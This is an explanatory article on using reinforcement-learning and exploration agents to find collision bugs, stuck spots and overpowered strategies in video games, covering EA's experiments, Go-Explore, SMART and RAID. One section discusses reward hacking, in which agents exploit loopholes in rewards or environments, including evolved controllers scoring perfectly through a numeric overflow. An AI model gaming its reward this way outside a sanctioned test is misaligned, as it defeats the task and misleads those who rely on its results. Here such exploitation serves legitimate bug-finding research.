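# Using exploit-finding agents to test games and discover bugs

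## What exploit-finding test agents do

An exploit-finding test agent is a program that plays a video game to help the game's developers find flaws, such as a wall that does not stop the player or a tactic that wins far too often. Many of these agents use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

### The missing wall

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020) at Electronic Arts (EA) tried the idea on a very small scale. They built a test level named "Exploit", in which a character has to reach a set of goals and one wall lacks a collision mesh, the invisible shape a game uses to detect when objects touch. The wall is still visible, but a player can walk straight through it.

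They compared two testers in this level. One was a scripted bot, a test player that follows rules a programmer wrote by hand and does not learn. It found its way with a navigation mesh, a precomputed map of the surfaces scripted characters can walk on. The map held no route through the wall, so the bot walked round it and would have done so on every run.

The other tester was an RL agent, a program that observes the game, chooses actions and gets a score for the results. At each step it received a list of numbers: the goal's position relative to its own, its speed and orientation, whether it was climbing or touching the ground, and the readings of twelve rays cast in various directions. It could move, turn, sidestep and jump, which is roughly what a gamepad allows. The policy is the rule that turns the numbers into an action, and training changes that rule. The agent earned a small reward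 whenever it moved towards a goal and lost the same amount whenever it moved away. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, runs the current policy for a while, then shifts it towards the actions that earned more reward, keeping each shift small.

Agents lose reward when a detour takes them away from the goal but not when they go straight through the faulty wall, even though nothing in that reward concerns walls, routes or bugs. After five million training steps the agents were still wandering, and a heat map shows their positions spread evenly over the level. The heat map from the end of training shows a nearly optimal path to the goals through the wall.

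The experiment shows how an agent can find an exploit, but it doesn't establish a success rate, because the researchers made the hole themselves, knew where to look, and did not report how many training runs found it. The agent may also have had an easier job than a person would. In many game engines, a cast ray registers only objects that have a collision shape. If that was true here, the agent detected the broken wall as open space. Bergdahl and colleagues do not discuss this. They do argue that an RL agent's ignorance of how people are supposed to play a game, usually a handicap, is useful for finding exploits.

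A companion level, "Stuck Player", contained five areas that trap any character who enters. The agents trained with the same algorithm, observations and reward as before, and the researchers plotted where each agent stood when its time ran out. The end positions clustered visibly in all five areas. Unlike the hole in the wall, a trap gives the agent no reward, so a well-trained policy would learn to avoid it. Agents enter these areas by accident while they are still learning, so a tester who kept only the final policy and discarded the training record could miss the traps.

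With only one training server and four machines running the game, the agents made about 10,000 interactions a second. The game repeated each chosen action three times, which gives 30,000 actions a second. Bergdahl and colleagues assume that a person manages ten actions a second, so they equate the setup with 3,000 human players. That comparison counts only button presses and somewhat overstates the agents' testing capacity, because a human tester can find a hole in a wall by pushing against it once. Training took between 50 million and 1,000 million frames depending on the level, where a frame is one step of the game's clock. If one interaction counts as one frame, training took between an hour and a half and a little over a day.

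The researchers suggest using the agents' training time as a measure of how difficult a level would be for people. The agents needed 88 million frames to reach 80 per cent of the maximum reward in the Exploit level, and 342 million in a level with climbing and moving platforms. The researchers did not check these figures against human players.

### Why studios want such agents

Exploit-finding test agents are appealing mostly because they save labour. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing in AAA Games* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) reports that *Battlefield V*, a large multiplayer shooter from EA, had 601 features to test, and that testing them by hand would have taken around half a million hours, or about 300 work-years. The testing workload grows with every game in the series.

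EA's scripted bots already cover many of these cases, but they need people who can write the scripts, and some behaviour is hard or impossible to script. A change to the game is also likely to break the script, whereas a studio can often retrain an RL agent on the new version with the same reward. As the missing wall showed, a bot that moves only along its navigation mesh goes where the developers expected characters to go, but the faults that interest a tester are often elsewhere. For instance, areas that trap the player tend to be in places where nobody expected a player to go, which the mesh rarely covers.

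Manual playtesting is still the most widespread way to test games in the industry, according to *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023). As an example of the damage a failure can do, the paper cites *Cyberpunk 2077*, which disappeared from the PlayStation Store because of its poor quality after seven years and millions of dollars of development. The EA researchers found in production that RL works best on single, well-isolated tasks alongside scripted tests, and they never claimed it would take over testing. EA later used it in this way for the parts of two big games that were hardest to script.

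### Kinds of fault

The kind of fault determines what counts as a find. Butt and colleagues reviewed 189 sources, including research papers, developers' accounts of finished projects and videos of game bugs, and identified 63 categories of bug. A few broader terms are enough for exploit-finding agents.

The broadest term is *glitch*, meaning any behaviour of the game that its makers did not intend. Many glitches are useless. In *Guacamelee*, for example, a player could get locked in a fighting arena with nothing left to do, the same sort of fault as EA's five traps.

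An exploit gives the player an advantage through a glitch or an oversight in the design. For example, a player might walk through a wall to save time, or hide from opponents inside a solid object in a multiplayer match.

A place in the game world is out of bounds if players were not meant to reach it. In *Mass Effect*, one enemy's attack could throw the main character through a wall and into the void around the level, and players of *Fallout* sometimes got into areas that were still under construction. Such places may be of no use to the player, and some exploits don't lead out of bounds at all. The hole in EA's wall, for example, was a shortcut between two ordinary parts of the level.

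A balance fault is harder to identify than a wall that fails to stop the player, because every line of code may do what the programmer meant and the game may still be too easy, too hard or impossible to win. Butt and colleagues mention *The Political Machine*, an election game in which the computer's George Washington won every state, so players could get no further. They count this as a bug because the game did not behave as its designers expected. Of the 78 academic studies they reviewed, 20 deal with balance. They also admit that words like "too easy" are very subjective. An agent can report that a tactic wins 70 per cent of the time, but the designers have to decide how often it may win before it counts as broken.

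### Reward hacking as the wanted result

In most of machine learning, the agent's behavior in the Exploit level would count as reward hacking, a kind of training failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task, and explains that a policy optimizes the reward as implemented, regardless of what the designer intended.

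That definition fits the missing wall only loosely, since there was little wrong with the reward. The researchers wanted the agent to reach the goals, and it did. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between flawed rewards and flawed environments. In the first case, the agent scores well by doing something that the rules allow but nobody wanted. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the environment contains a glitch or an omission that lets the agent bypass the challenge. Developers can fix the first by rewriting the reward and the second by repairing the environment. EA's missing wall is clearly an environment problem, although *AI Finds A Way* also notes that the boundary is fuzzy, since reward and environment define the task jointly.

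An agent that exploits the environment finds a bug in the game, which is what the studio wants, while one that exploits the reward finds a bug in the tester's own setup and wastes computing time. If EA had rewarded its agents for approaching a goal without penalizing them for moving away, an agent could have collected reward by shuffling back and forth on one spot, without ever coming near the wall. The equal penalty for retreating prevents this. Testers who use exploit-finding agents therefore still have to design the reward carefully, so that the flaws the agents find are in the game.

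People noticed that agents could reveal bugs by exploiting them well before anyone set out to use agents for that purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection, has a section on "unintended debugging". One anecdote is about NERO, a game released in 2005 in which players train robots by evolution and can put up walls for them to learn to walk around. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them climb the vertical walls. The team had to fix the bug before the robots would walk around the walls.

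In 1997, a researcher named Feldt was evolving a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck, and almost immediately got controllers with suspiciously perfect scores. They applied so much force that the number overflowed in the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which counted as no stress on the plane or the pilot. The controllers were terrible solutions, but they led Feldt to think about using evolution to find software bugs on purpose. That work became an early part of what is now called search-based software engineering.

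Human speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, have spent decades doing the same search by hand and with emulators, looking for walls they can pass through and levels they can skip. Because they are judged on time, they have no more reason than EA's agent to take the route the designers intended.

### Reaching, triggering and recognising

Walking through a wall is still not the same as finding a bug. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, break a find into three events that have to happen in order. In plain words, their formula is:

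P(found) = P(reach) × P(trigger given reach) × P(recognise given trigger)

P stands for probability. The product is exact because a tester must reach a fault to trigger it, and a find counts only if the tester can point to evidence of the fault's effects.

Reaching the missing wall means getting it into view. Any tester is almost certain to do this in a level as small as Exploit. It is less certain on a map of several square kilometres, where a hole in a wall with no goal behind it could go unvisited for a long time.

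The tester has to walk into the wall to trigger the fault. The scripted bot may pass right by, but its probability of pushing against the wall is zero, so the whole product is zero however many copies of the bot the studio runs. A human player is a little more likely to trigger the fault, though most people turn aside when they see a wall. The trained RL agent's probability is close to one because its reward encourages it to push against the wall. Some faults, such as a chair hanging in mid-air, need no trigger because anyone who looks can see them. In such cases, Yang and colleagues treat reaching and triggering the fault as the same event.

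EA's agent did not recognise the fault. Its reward went up, and a log of the training would have looked healthy. People recognised the fault by looking at a heat map and knowing that there was supposed to be a wall. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats encountering a fault and recognising it as different capabilities and notes that even a skilled player can miss a defect. Building a test oracle, the part of a system that decides whether behaviour is correct, is therefore a separate job from training the agent.

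Because the factors multiply, improving the wrong one achieves little. A hypothetical tester that reaches 90 per cent of the faults in a level, triggers half of those and recognises 40 per cent of what it triggers will find 18 per cent of the faults. Perfect navigation would raise that only to 20 per cent, while doubling the recognition rate would raise it to 36 per cent.

Running more agents helps with the first two factors. If a single run reaches and triggers a fault with probability ρ, then K independent runs do so at least once with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^K, so twenty runs with a one-in-ten chance each trigger it about 88 per cent of the time. But copies of one trained policy tend to take the same path, so their runs are not independent, and a copy that repeats an earlier exploit finds nothing new. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026)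 met this problem at EA with the ice hockey game *NHL 26*, where RL tended to settle on a single way to score. They trained a varied population of agents instead, and a single experiment produced six scoring exploits much like those that playtesters had found in hours-long manual sessions.

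## Rewarding agents for covering the map

An agent rewarded for winning tends to stop exploring, as the *NHL 26* agents did when they settled on one way to score. Early in training, the agent's policy is close to random, so it tries many different things. Once it finds a route that earns a reward, training makes the actions along that route more likely. The agent then takes the route more often and sees less of everything else, and a detour now takes extra time and reduces its reward.

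Mu, Yoda and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent*, measured how much of a game's code agents miss when they are rewarded for completing tasks. They added dough and an oven to an open-source version of the cooking game *Overcooked* and trained agents on 21 new cooking tasks. Agents rewarded only for finishing a task succeeded in 65 per cent of their attempts and ran 55 per cent of the new lines of code. Extra rewards for the intermediate steps of each recipe raised the success rate to 96 per cent, but the agents ran only 52 per cent of the new lines. Agents that cook well never burn the food or combine the wrong ingredients, so the code for those cases goes untested.

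One remedy is to replace the goal with a curiosity reward, given for reaching states that agents have seldom or never visited. In the simplest version, the program counts visits to each state and reduces the reward with each visit, so no route stays rewarding for long.

### Counting visits on a 500-metre map

The EA group that built the missing wall tested this idea on a much larger map in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl et al., 2021). The map was 500 metres long, 500 metres wide and 50 metres high, with chains of jumps, climbable walls and elevators. The group planted faults in it, including missing collision boxes, design oversights and places where a character gets stuck. They didn't use a navigation mesh, because human players don't keep to one.

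The agents had much the same controls and ray readings as in the Exploit level, but they received their own position on the map instead of the position of a goal. In one version of the experiment, they also received a small first-person image. The researchers ran 320 agents across several machines to train a single shared policy with proximal policy optimization.

The program kept a list of visited points, which was empty at the start. Whenever an agent reported its position, the program looked for the nearest point on the list. If that point was more than 5 metres away, the agent's position went on the list as a new point with a count of 1. Otherwise, the count of the nearest point went up by one. The agent then received

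R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the count of the point it had reached. A new point therefore pays 0.499, a point with 250 visits pays 0.25, and a point with 500 visits pays nothing. Over its whole life, a point pays out about 125 and then it is exhausted. An agent that shuffles back and forth on one spot soon uses up the reward there. The game ran 3,000 steps a minute, so if every step counts as a visit, an agent standing still would drain a fresh point in ten seconds.

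The researchers chose the 5-metre spacing by trial and error. A smaller spacing means the program has to track many more points, while a larger one makes rewards so rare that the agents struggle to learn.

Each episode lasted one minute of game time. At first, all the agents started near the middle of the map at ground level. Later the program picked starting points from its list with a probability inversely proportional to their visit counts, so a point with 5 visits was a hundred times as likely to be chosen as a point with 500. It used only points where an agent had already stood, so no character started in mid-air or in a place the agents hadn't found themselves. Without these restarts, an agent that needed fifty seconds to climb a tower would have only ten left to explore the top.

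Gordillo and colleagues estimated that the map had about 25,000 reachable points. The curious agents covered around 90 per cent of it in 24 hours, and those with a camera image did better than those with rays alone. A random policy reached only the easy areas and failed, for example, to reach the top of a block that required a series of jumps from rock to rock. Both had the same restarts, so the curious agents covered more because of what they had learned about moving.

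### From visits to bug leads

A list of visited points reveals few bugs until someone compares it with what the designers intended. One way is to draw a boundary around the area where players are supposed to stay. When an agent crosses the boundary, the episode ends, and the program saves the agent's path only if the crossing is well away from those already saved. A designer therefore gets one example per hole instead of thousands.

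One saved path went through a section of wall whose collision box the team had removed on purpose. Another revealed an unplanned fault in an early version of the map, where agents got stuck in a gap between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and over the boundary. The team fixed this by closing the gap. They also drew boundaries around two smaller regions that were meant to be unreachable, and the agents got into one of them.

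To find traps, the researchers again looked at where agents were when their time ran out, but this time the program counted how often this happened at each point and flagged unusually high counts. This revealed all the planted traps and a gap between two platforms that the designers had overlooked. A high count is a reason to inspect a place but doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it, since one area of the map was meant to trap anyone who fell in.

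The last tool was a connectivity graph, which draws an arrow from one point to another when an agent has moved between them. A designer can pick a start and a target and see a route pieced together from the agents' movements. The elevator was supposed to be the only way up to one raised platform, but the route went straight up a corner of the wall, where the slope was climbable. After the team changed the slope, the route used the elevator.

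A list of visited points would have missed that fault, because players are allowed on top of the platform. The same goes for the missing wall in EA's earlier experiment. If agents have already visited both sides, walking through the hole earns them no novelty reward and only adds an arrow to the graph.

The evidence that these agents cover the map is stronger than the evidence that they find bugs. Gordillo and colleagues averaged their coverage curves over five runs, but in the bug-finding test they planted the faults and read the plots themselves. They don't report how many suspected bugs turned out to be harmless, or how many of the planted faults the random policy would have exposed.

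### Exploring without a learned policy

Some explorers need no training. Walk Monster, a tool from the development of the 2016 puzzle game *The Witness*, tested where a player could walk and looked for places where the player could get stranded or stuck inside an object. Gordillo and colleagues call its results impressive given its simple rules, but they note that movement in *The Witness* is two-dimensional in practice. The programmer Casey Muratori wrote about the tool in 2012. In his 2018 lecture *Killing the Walk Monster*, he presented the finished game's movement system, which he describes as provably robust. If a studio can get such a proof, it is more useful than a coverage figure because it also holds for places no tester tried.

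Muratori's blog led another developer to a method called rapidly exploring random trees. Monter's *Rapidly Exploring Random Trees* describes using the method to find places where players fall through the ground or get stuck. The program picks a random spot in the game world, finds the closest place it has already reached, tries to move from there towards the spot, and adds the result to the tree as a new branch. Most random spots fall in the large unexplored areas, so the tree keeps growing into them.

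In *Taking the Scenic Route*, Zhan, Aytemiz and Smith (2018) applied the method to console games, where a state includes more than the player's position on a map. They used an emulator that can save and reload the whole game. A neural network turned each screenshot into 256 numbers, and the program grew the tree in the space of those numbers. To add a branch, it reloaded a saved state and held a randomly chosen combination of buttons for half a second.

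In *Super Mario World*, the tree got from the console's start-up to actual play within two minutes. Starting inside the first level, it could finish the level within five minutes. Pressing random buttons without a tree started the game almost as quickly as a human volunteer did but soon stopped producing anything new. Pressing random buttons for half the time, then growing trees from the states this had found, worked best. Across games from the Atari 2600 to the Nintendo 64, no method was consistently best, and some automatic runs beat the human ones. The human standard was modest, though, since the *Super Mario World* volunteer was one of the researchers and, by their own account, not an expert. The researchers measured the variety of the moments reached and did not look for bugs.

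Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, found that relying on random actions can work in a complex 3D world, which Gordillo and colleagues had doubted. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that researchers had earlier used on Atari games. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one, explores from there, and adds any new places it finds. Lu and colleagues saved a new place whenever an agent was more than a metre from every saved one. The agents acted at random and were returned to a place in the archive every 128 steps.

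With 16 agents on one machine, this method covered a city map of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres in ten hours. On a small map, it consistently found both planted bugs: a boundary wall that agents could get on top of and a solid block that they could enter. The researchers used the navigation mesh as a record of which places the designers expected to be reachable. They flagged any place more than 3 metres from the mesh as a possible escape, and any part of the mesh that no agent reached as possibly blocked.

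On the city map, agents that restarted near unreached parts of the mesh covered the mesh fastest, but they found far fewer distinct positions than agents that restarted from rarely visited places. The first method suits a tester who mainly wants to know whether players can get everywhere they should. Restarting from rarely visited places looks better for finding exploits, since the first method sends agents back to where the designers already expected players to go.

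Lu and colleagues also tried a learned curiosity reward called random network distillation, in which one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose random weights never change. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, so the prediction error can serve as a reward for novelty. Even with the same restarts as Go-Explore, agents trained this way explored faster at first but then fell behind the random agents. The researchers suggest that the trained agents may have preferred areas where they had received rewards before.

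This seems to contradict EA's result, where random agents with restarts did badly, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Random movement is most useful just after a restart at the edge of known territory, and Lu's agents restarted every 128 steps, while EA's restarted every 3,000. Lu's saved places were also only a metre apart, which may have helped on difficult ground because one lucky jump onto the next rock is enough for a new starting point. EA's random agents may have needed several lucky jumps in a row. This is only a guess, since a 5-metre spacing worked slightly better on Lu's small map. Lu and colleagues also didn't test EA's visit counts, which avoid the risk of a neural network forgetting where the agents have been.

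### Screens, goals and code

All the 3D explorers above need access to the character's position, which an outside testing company may not have. In *Inspector*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022) gave their agent only screenshots and rewarded it with random network distillation. The agent covered more of the map than a human tester in both of the sample games they tried, which were made for Unreal Engine, a widely used set of tools for building games. It also found a corner where a player could stand in mid-air after a jump, and a rock that a character could walk into. Liu and colleagues call these "potential" bugs and report no confirmation from the developers.

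An agent that only looks for new places may never get far enough into a game to find bugs in its harder parts, such as one that appears only after a difficult fight. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie et al., 2019) therefore trains agents both to win and to explore. It combines RL with an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds a population of policies, and multi-objective optimization, which can keep a policy that explores well even when another wins more often. The researchers first analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games to decide what the agents should look for. In tests on a simple game and two commercial ones, Wuji found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. Three is a small number, but confirmed bugs are stronger evidence that a testing method works than high coverage is.

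Mu and colleagues went further and rewarded agents for running particular code. Their system, SMART, tests game updates. It compares the old and new source code and lists the lines and branches that changed, where a branch is one outcome of a decision in the program. A language model then splits the new task into ordered steps, such as chopping a tomato and baking a pizza, writes a reward for each, and matches the changed code to the steps. The agent can earn the step rewards in every episode, but it gets a bonus for a piece of changed code only the first time that code runs. Once it has learned the usual way to complete the task, it can earn more bonuses only by doing something unusual.

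The *Overcooked* results show how differently these rewards work:

| What the agent was rewarded for | Attempts completed | Distinct states visited | Changed lines and branches reached | Share of changed lines run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finishing the task | 65% | 23,171 | 165 | 55% |
| Finishing the task, plus curiosity | 62% | 27,130 | 167 | 53% |
| Running changed code only | 5% | 13,754 | 90 | 31% |
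| SMART: steps and changed code | 98% | 23,730 | 290 | 93% |

With a curiosity bonus, the agent reached 17 per cent more states but covered hardly any more of the changed code. Mu and colleagues conclude that a new state often involves no new code, which makes sense because the agent can reach new states just by moving around the kitchen. However, their test gave curiosity little weight. The bonus was at most 0.01 a step, compared with a penalty of 0.1 a step and a reward of 200 for finishing the task. An agent with EA's much stronger curiosity reward might have behaved differently.

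The agent rewarded only for running changed code did no better than random play. Most of that code runs late in a recipe, and without rewards for the earlier steps, the agent almost never reached it. This supports the reasoning behind Wuji, that an agent can't reach some of a game's bugs unless it can play the game.

Mu and colleagues report SMART's coverage but not how many bugs it found. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* recommends comparing such methods by the faults and behaviours they expose within the same testing budget, because a function can run and still do the wrong thing. None of the experiments here makes that comparison across the main approaches, so it is unclear which finds the most bugs for a given budget.

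### The same place with a different history

The main weakness of map coverage is that it doesn't account for how the character reached a position or what it did on the way. In a simple example that Liu and colleagues leave for future work, a player has to pick up a key in one room before a door will open in another. A reward for new positions counts the spot in front of the door as the same place with or without the key.

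A glitch can require much more exact input than a door. Suppose a wall lets the player through only after five exact inputs in front of it, each chosen from eight possibilities, which makes 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences. Under EA's formula, the reward at that spot runs out after 500 visits. Even if every visit began a fresh random attempt, the chance of hitting the right sequence by then would be about 1.5 per cent. The agent gets no reward for the first four correct inputs because they don't take the character anywhere new, and the restart rule moves agents to places with fewer visits. The coverage map would show the spot as thoroughly explored even though the agents had probably missed the glitch.

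Agents find some faults of this sort anyway, because the location itself forces the sequence of events that triggers them. EA's physics engine threw characters into the sky only after they had been stuck in a gap for a while, but any agent that fell into the gap could not get out. Agents are much less likely to trigger a glitch by accident if a player has to perform it on purpose.

One fix is to count more than position, but the number of states quickly becomes too large to visit. If the program also records whether the character holds the key, the number of states doubles. With twenty such yes-or-no facts, EA's 25,000 points become about 26 billion states.

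Rewarding an agent for each new state of the game's full memory would be worse still. The memory holds everything from the past that can affect what happens next, but it also holds clocks and animation counters that change on every frame, so the agent could collect its reward by standing still. Testers therefore have to choose which facts to count, which means guessing in advance what the glitches will depend on. Screenshots show some effects of past events, such as an open door, but not a hidden counter. Starting exploration from recordings of human play can supply some useful histories, but only those that somebody has already played.

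Code coverage can guide agents instead, since a character with a key may run different code at a door than a character without one. *CA2* (2026) trains agents to reach a chosen function in the source code and, like Mu and colleagues, points out that covering a game's states doesn't guarantee covering its code. But a line of code can run safely many times and fail only after an unusual series of events. Mu and colleagues found that some of the changed code SMART had missed was there to handle events like these, such as stacking ingredients in an illegal order or using the oven after leaving it idle for a long time. The agent had little reason to try the oven case, since it lost reward for every step it waited.

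## Searching for strategies that win too often

A tactic that wins too often may work without the agent reaching unusual places or triggering unusual code, so a coverage reward gives the agent little reason to find it. Testers who want to find such tactics have to go back to rewarding wins and deal with agents that settle on one way to win. EA's work on *NHL 26* is a simple case because the agent has only one opponent to beat.

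### One goalie and two shots

Playtesters at EA look for weaknesses in the game's computer-controlled goalie, and they have to start again whenever developers change the goalie or the gameplay. To automate some of this work, Fuchs and colleagues gave an RL agent control of a forward who starts near the centre line and faces only the goalie. They used a pre-release version of the game and switched off most of the graphics to speed it up.

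The agent observes the position, speed and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalie relative to itself, along with its own last eight actions. It has some of a player's gamepad controls: two sticks for skating and handling the hockey stick, and five buttons for dekes, which are feints that draw the goalie out of position. The researchers let the agent act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements, because a program that could change its action on every frame might win through reflexes that no person has.

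The agent earned a reward for every goal. To make learning easier, it also earned rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game rated as promising. Training stopped when the agent scored on 90 per cent of its attempts or went 50,000 steps without improving.

Fuchs and colleagues first ran this training 20 times, changing only the random starting conditions. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. Nine agents learned only a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven learned only a backhand from the right. The training algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, is designed to keep an agent's choices varied for as long as possible, so a careless setup doesn't explain why the agents found only two shots. A studio with only this tool would have to fix the goalie against both shots before it could expect to see a third. If the designers were happy for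 players to score in those two ways, the tool would still keep reporting them.

### Withholding reward for known strategies

The researchers' remedy, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains agents one after another and stops paying for what earlier agents found. After the first agent has finished training, the program lets its best version score 100 goals. It records the average position of the puck before the shot and the most common type of shot, and adds this pair to a list of known strategies. Then a new agent starts from nothing with the same reward as before, except that

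reward = 0 if the shot is within 2 metres of a known strategy that used the same type of shot.

A backhand from the same spot as a known snapshot still earns the full reward, and so does a snapshot taken 3 metres from that spot. Strategies that score on fewer than 10 per cent of attempts don't go on the list, because the agent may have got stuck and a later agent might do better with the same shot.

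The 2-metre rule came from the game developers' feedback. Other methods for producing varied agents often learn a measure of difference while the agents train, which can make training unstable. With RAID, the list stays fixed while each agent trains. A playtester who wants more variety can change 2 metres to 4 without knowing RL, and can also start with a list of strategies that the designers intended or couldn't fix.

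On one PC with a single graphics card, ten agents took 14 hours and thirty took 48 hours. In each of two experiments, the first ten agents found both of the original shots and eight more strategies. The agents could find the six exploits that playtesters already knew because the researchers used an outdated version of the game.

Those six matches are good evidence that the agents find weaknesses that matter to a studio. They don't show that the agents find weaknesses people have missed, because the study reports no exploit that was new to the playtesters. It also doesn't give the number of known exploits that the agents failed to find. People still had to decide which strategies were exploits, and EA has not published which ones were, to avoid helping players use them.

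Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. The program recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it missed these goals until the researchers changed it to use the puck's last position before the goal. Using an average position also fails to rule out some shots. One agent had two favourite spots and chose between them based on where it started, so about a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from the average, and later agents could still earn reward for those shots. If the two spots had been far enough apart, the average would have fallen between them and ruled out neither.

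Later agents found fewer new strategies. In the longer experiment, the first ten agents all passed the 10 per cent mark, but eleven of the next twenty did not, and the last eleven agents added only three strategies before the researchers stopped. The goalie may have had few other weaknesses, or the remaining ones may have been too hard to learn without learning the easier shots first. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

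### Checking a repair

If the developers repair the goalie and RAID no longer finds the exploit, they can't conclude that the repair worked, because the new search might have missed the exploit even in the old version. The two experiments ran on the same game, yet each found a strategy that the other did not.

Nine of the 20 ordinary runs found the left-hand snapshot, so a single new run would miss it about 55 per cent of the time even if nobody had changed the goalie. Five new runs would all miss it about 5 per cent of the time. This shot is one of the two that agents find most easily, so the risk of missing the others is presumably higher.

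Running the old agent against the new goalie doesn't show whether the exploit is gone either. The agent's policy fits the old goalie's exact behaviour, so a slight change can make it fail even if a person could still score with the same move by shooting a moment later. Fuchs and colleagues therefore have playtesters check the repair by imitating the strategy in the new version of the game.

### Tables of win rates

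The goalie is always the same opponent. In many games, players first choose a deck of cards, a character or a weapon, and a choice that beats one opponent may lose to another. Players and designers call this layer of choices the metagame. Testing it usually goes like this:

1. For each option, train or script a player that uses it as well as possible.
2. Let the players meet in pairs many times, and write the results into a table of win rates.
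3. Solve the table for its equilibrium, a mix of options against which no single option wins more than half its games.
4. Look for options that beat everything and for options that the equilibrium never uses.
5. Change a number in the game, such as a weapon's damage, and start again.

Suppose a game has three decks, A, B and C. A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. At equilibrium, players use each deck a third of the time, and each deck wins half its games against that mix. If one player uses A more often, C becomes a better choice for everyone else.

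Now suppose that a new card lets A beat C 60 per cent of the time as well:

| Deck | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against an equal mix | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 56.7% | 100% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50.0% | 0% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 50% | 43.3% | 0% |

A is now the best choice whatever the opponent plays, so players stop using the other two decks. B's average win rate is exactly 50 per cent, but only because of its wins against C, which nobody has a reason to play any more. A designer who looked only at averages would think B was fine.

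A deck can also be worth playing even if it loses more often than it wins against an equal mix. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time in the original circle, instead of 60, the equilibrium becomes 25 per cent A, 25 per cent B and 50 per cent C. Making A stronger makes C the most popular deck, because C beats A. B now wins only 46.7 per cent of its games against an equal mix, but it is still worth playing because it beats C. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) studies imbalanced games that still give players a reason to use every option. It argues that such games encourage players to invent new decks, so a studio may not want to even out every win rate in the table.

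Filling in a table also takes many games. Near 50 per cent, the margin of error for a win rate is about 10 percentage points after 100 games and 1 point after 10,000. Fourteen decks make 91 pairings, and any change to the rules can alter the win rates for all of them.

### Taking an option away

A win-rate table measures each deck as a whole. To find out what matters inside a deck, testers can use restricted play, which Jaffe, Miller and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (2012). With this method, they answer a question about balance by checking whether a particular game is fair.

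To test whether a card is too important, designers can have two otherwise equal agents play many games and forbid one of them to use it. If the restricted agent still wins about half the games, players can do without the card, but if it wins only 20 per cent, the card is close to compulsory. Designers can also restrict a style of play, for instance by forbidding one agent to plan beyond the current turn to measure how much the game rewards planning. The agent has to adapt to each restriction, however. If it keeps trying to build up to a card it can't use, it will lose more often than it should, and the card will look more important than it is.

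Jaffe's group tried the method on an educational card game. In his dissertation, *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, Jaffe argues that earlier work largely ignored the players, although differences between players give many games their depth.

### Letting a program change the numbers

A program can also carry out the last step of the procedure, looking for changes that make the game fairer. In *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019), de Mesentier Silva, Fontaine and colleagues tried this on *Hearthstone*, a digital card game with over 2,000 cards. They chose three decks far from balanced. The hunter deck won about 7 per cent of its games against the paladin deck and 4 per cent against the warlock deck, and the paladin deck beat the warlock deck 74 per cent of the time.

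The decks contained 64 different cards with 180 adjustable numbers, such as a card's cost or attack strength. An evolutionary algorithm bred sets of changes, each of which could move any number up or down by as much as 3. Scripted players then tested every set, and the program scored it as

F = √(4/3 × the sum of (w − 0.5)² over the three pairings),

where w is the win rate in a pairing. Perfect balance scores 0, and the original decks scored 0.78.

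The best set of changes scored 0.006, but it added up to about 400 points of changes out of a possible 540. With changes that large, players would have had to relearn their cards. In a second experiment, the algorithm also tried to keep the changes small. It scored 0.008 with 154 points of changes, which is still a lot for three decks.

The scores are less precise than they look. With 100 games per pairing, chance alone would give perfectly balanced decks a score of around 0.1. An algorithm that tests many candidates and keeps the best will tend to keep ones that got lucky, and the winner of the first experiment scored 0.063 when the researchers tested it again. Its decks were much more even than the originals, but so few games can't distinguish a score of 0.006 from 0.008.

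A more serious limit, which de Mesentier Silva and colleagues acknowledge, is that the decks stayed the same after the cards changed. Real players would rebuild them, perhaps around a card that had just become too cheap. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) mentions the "Juggernaut patch" of *League of Legends* as a notorious case of a developer's changes causing a major, unintended shift.

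Designers don't always want equal win rates. Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020), in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, let the designer draw a graph of who should beat whom and how often. Their program adjusts the game until the measured win rates are close to those in the graph. They tested it on a small game they made, in which three robots, Torch, Nail and Saw, fight on a five-by-five grid. The program could change 16 numbers in the game. For each set of values, agents played 50 games per pairing, planning their moves by simulating possible continuations of the match.

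| Pairing | Target for equal robots | Result | Target for a circle | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Saw against Torch | 50% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| Saw against Nail | 50% | 64% | 30% | 36% |
| Torch against Nail | 50% | 52% | 70% | 69% |

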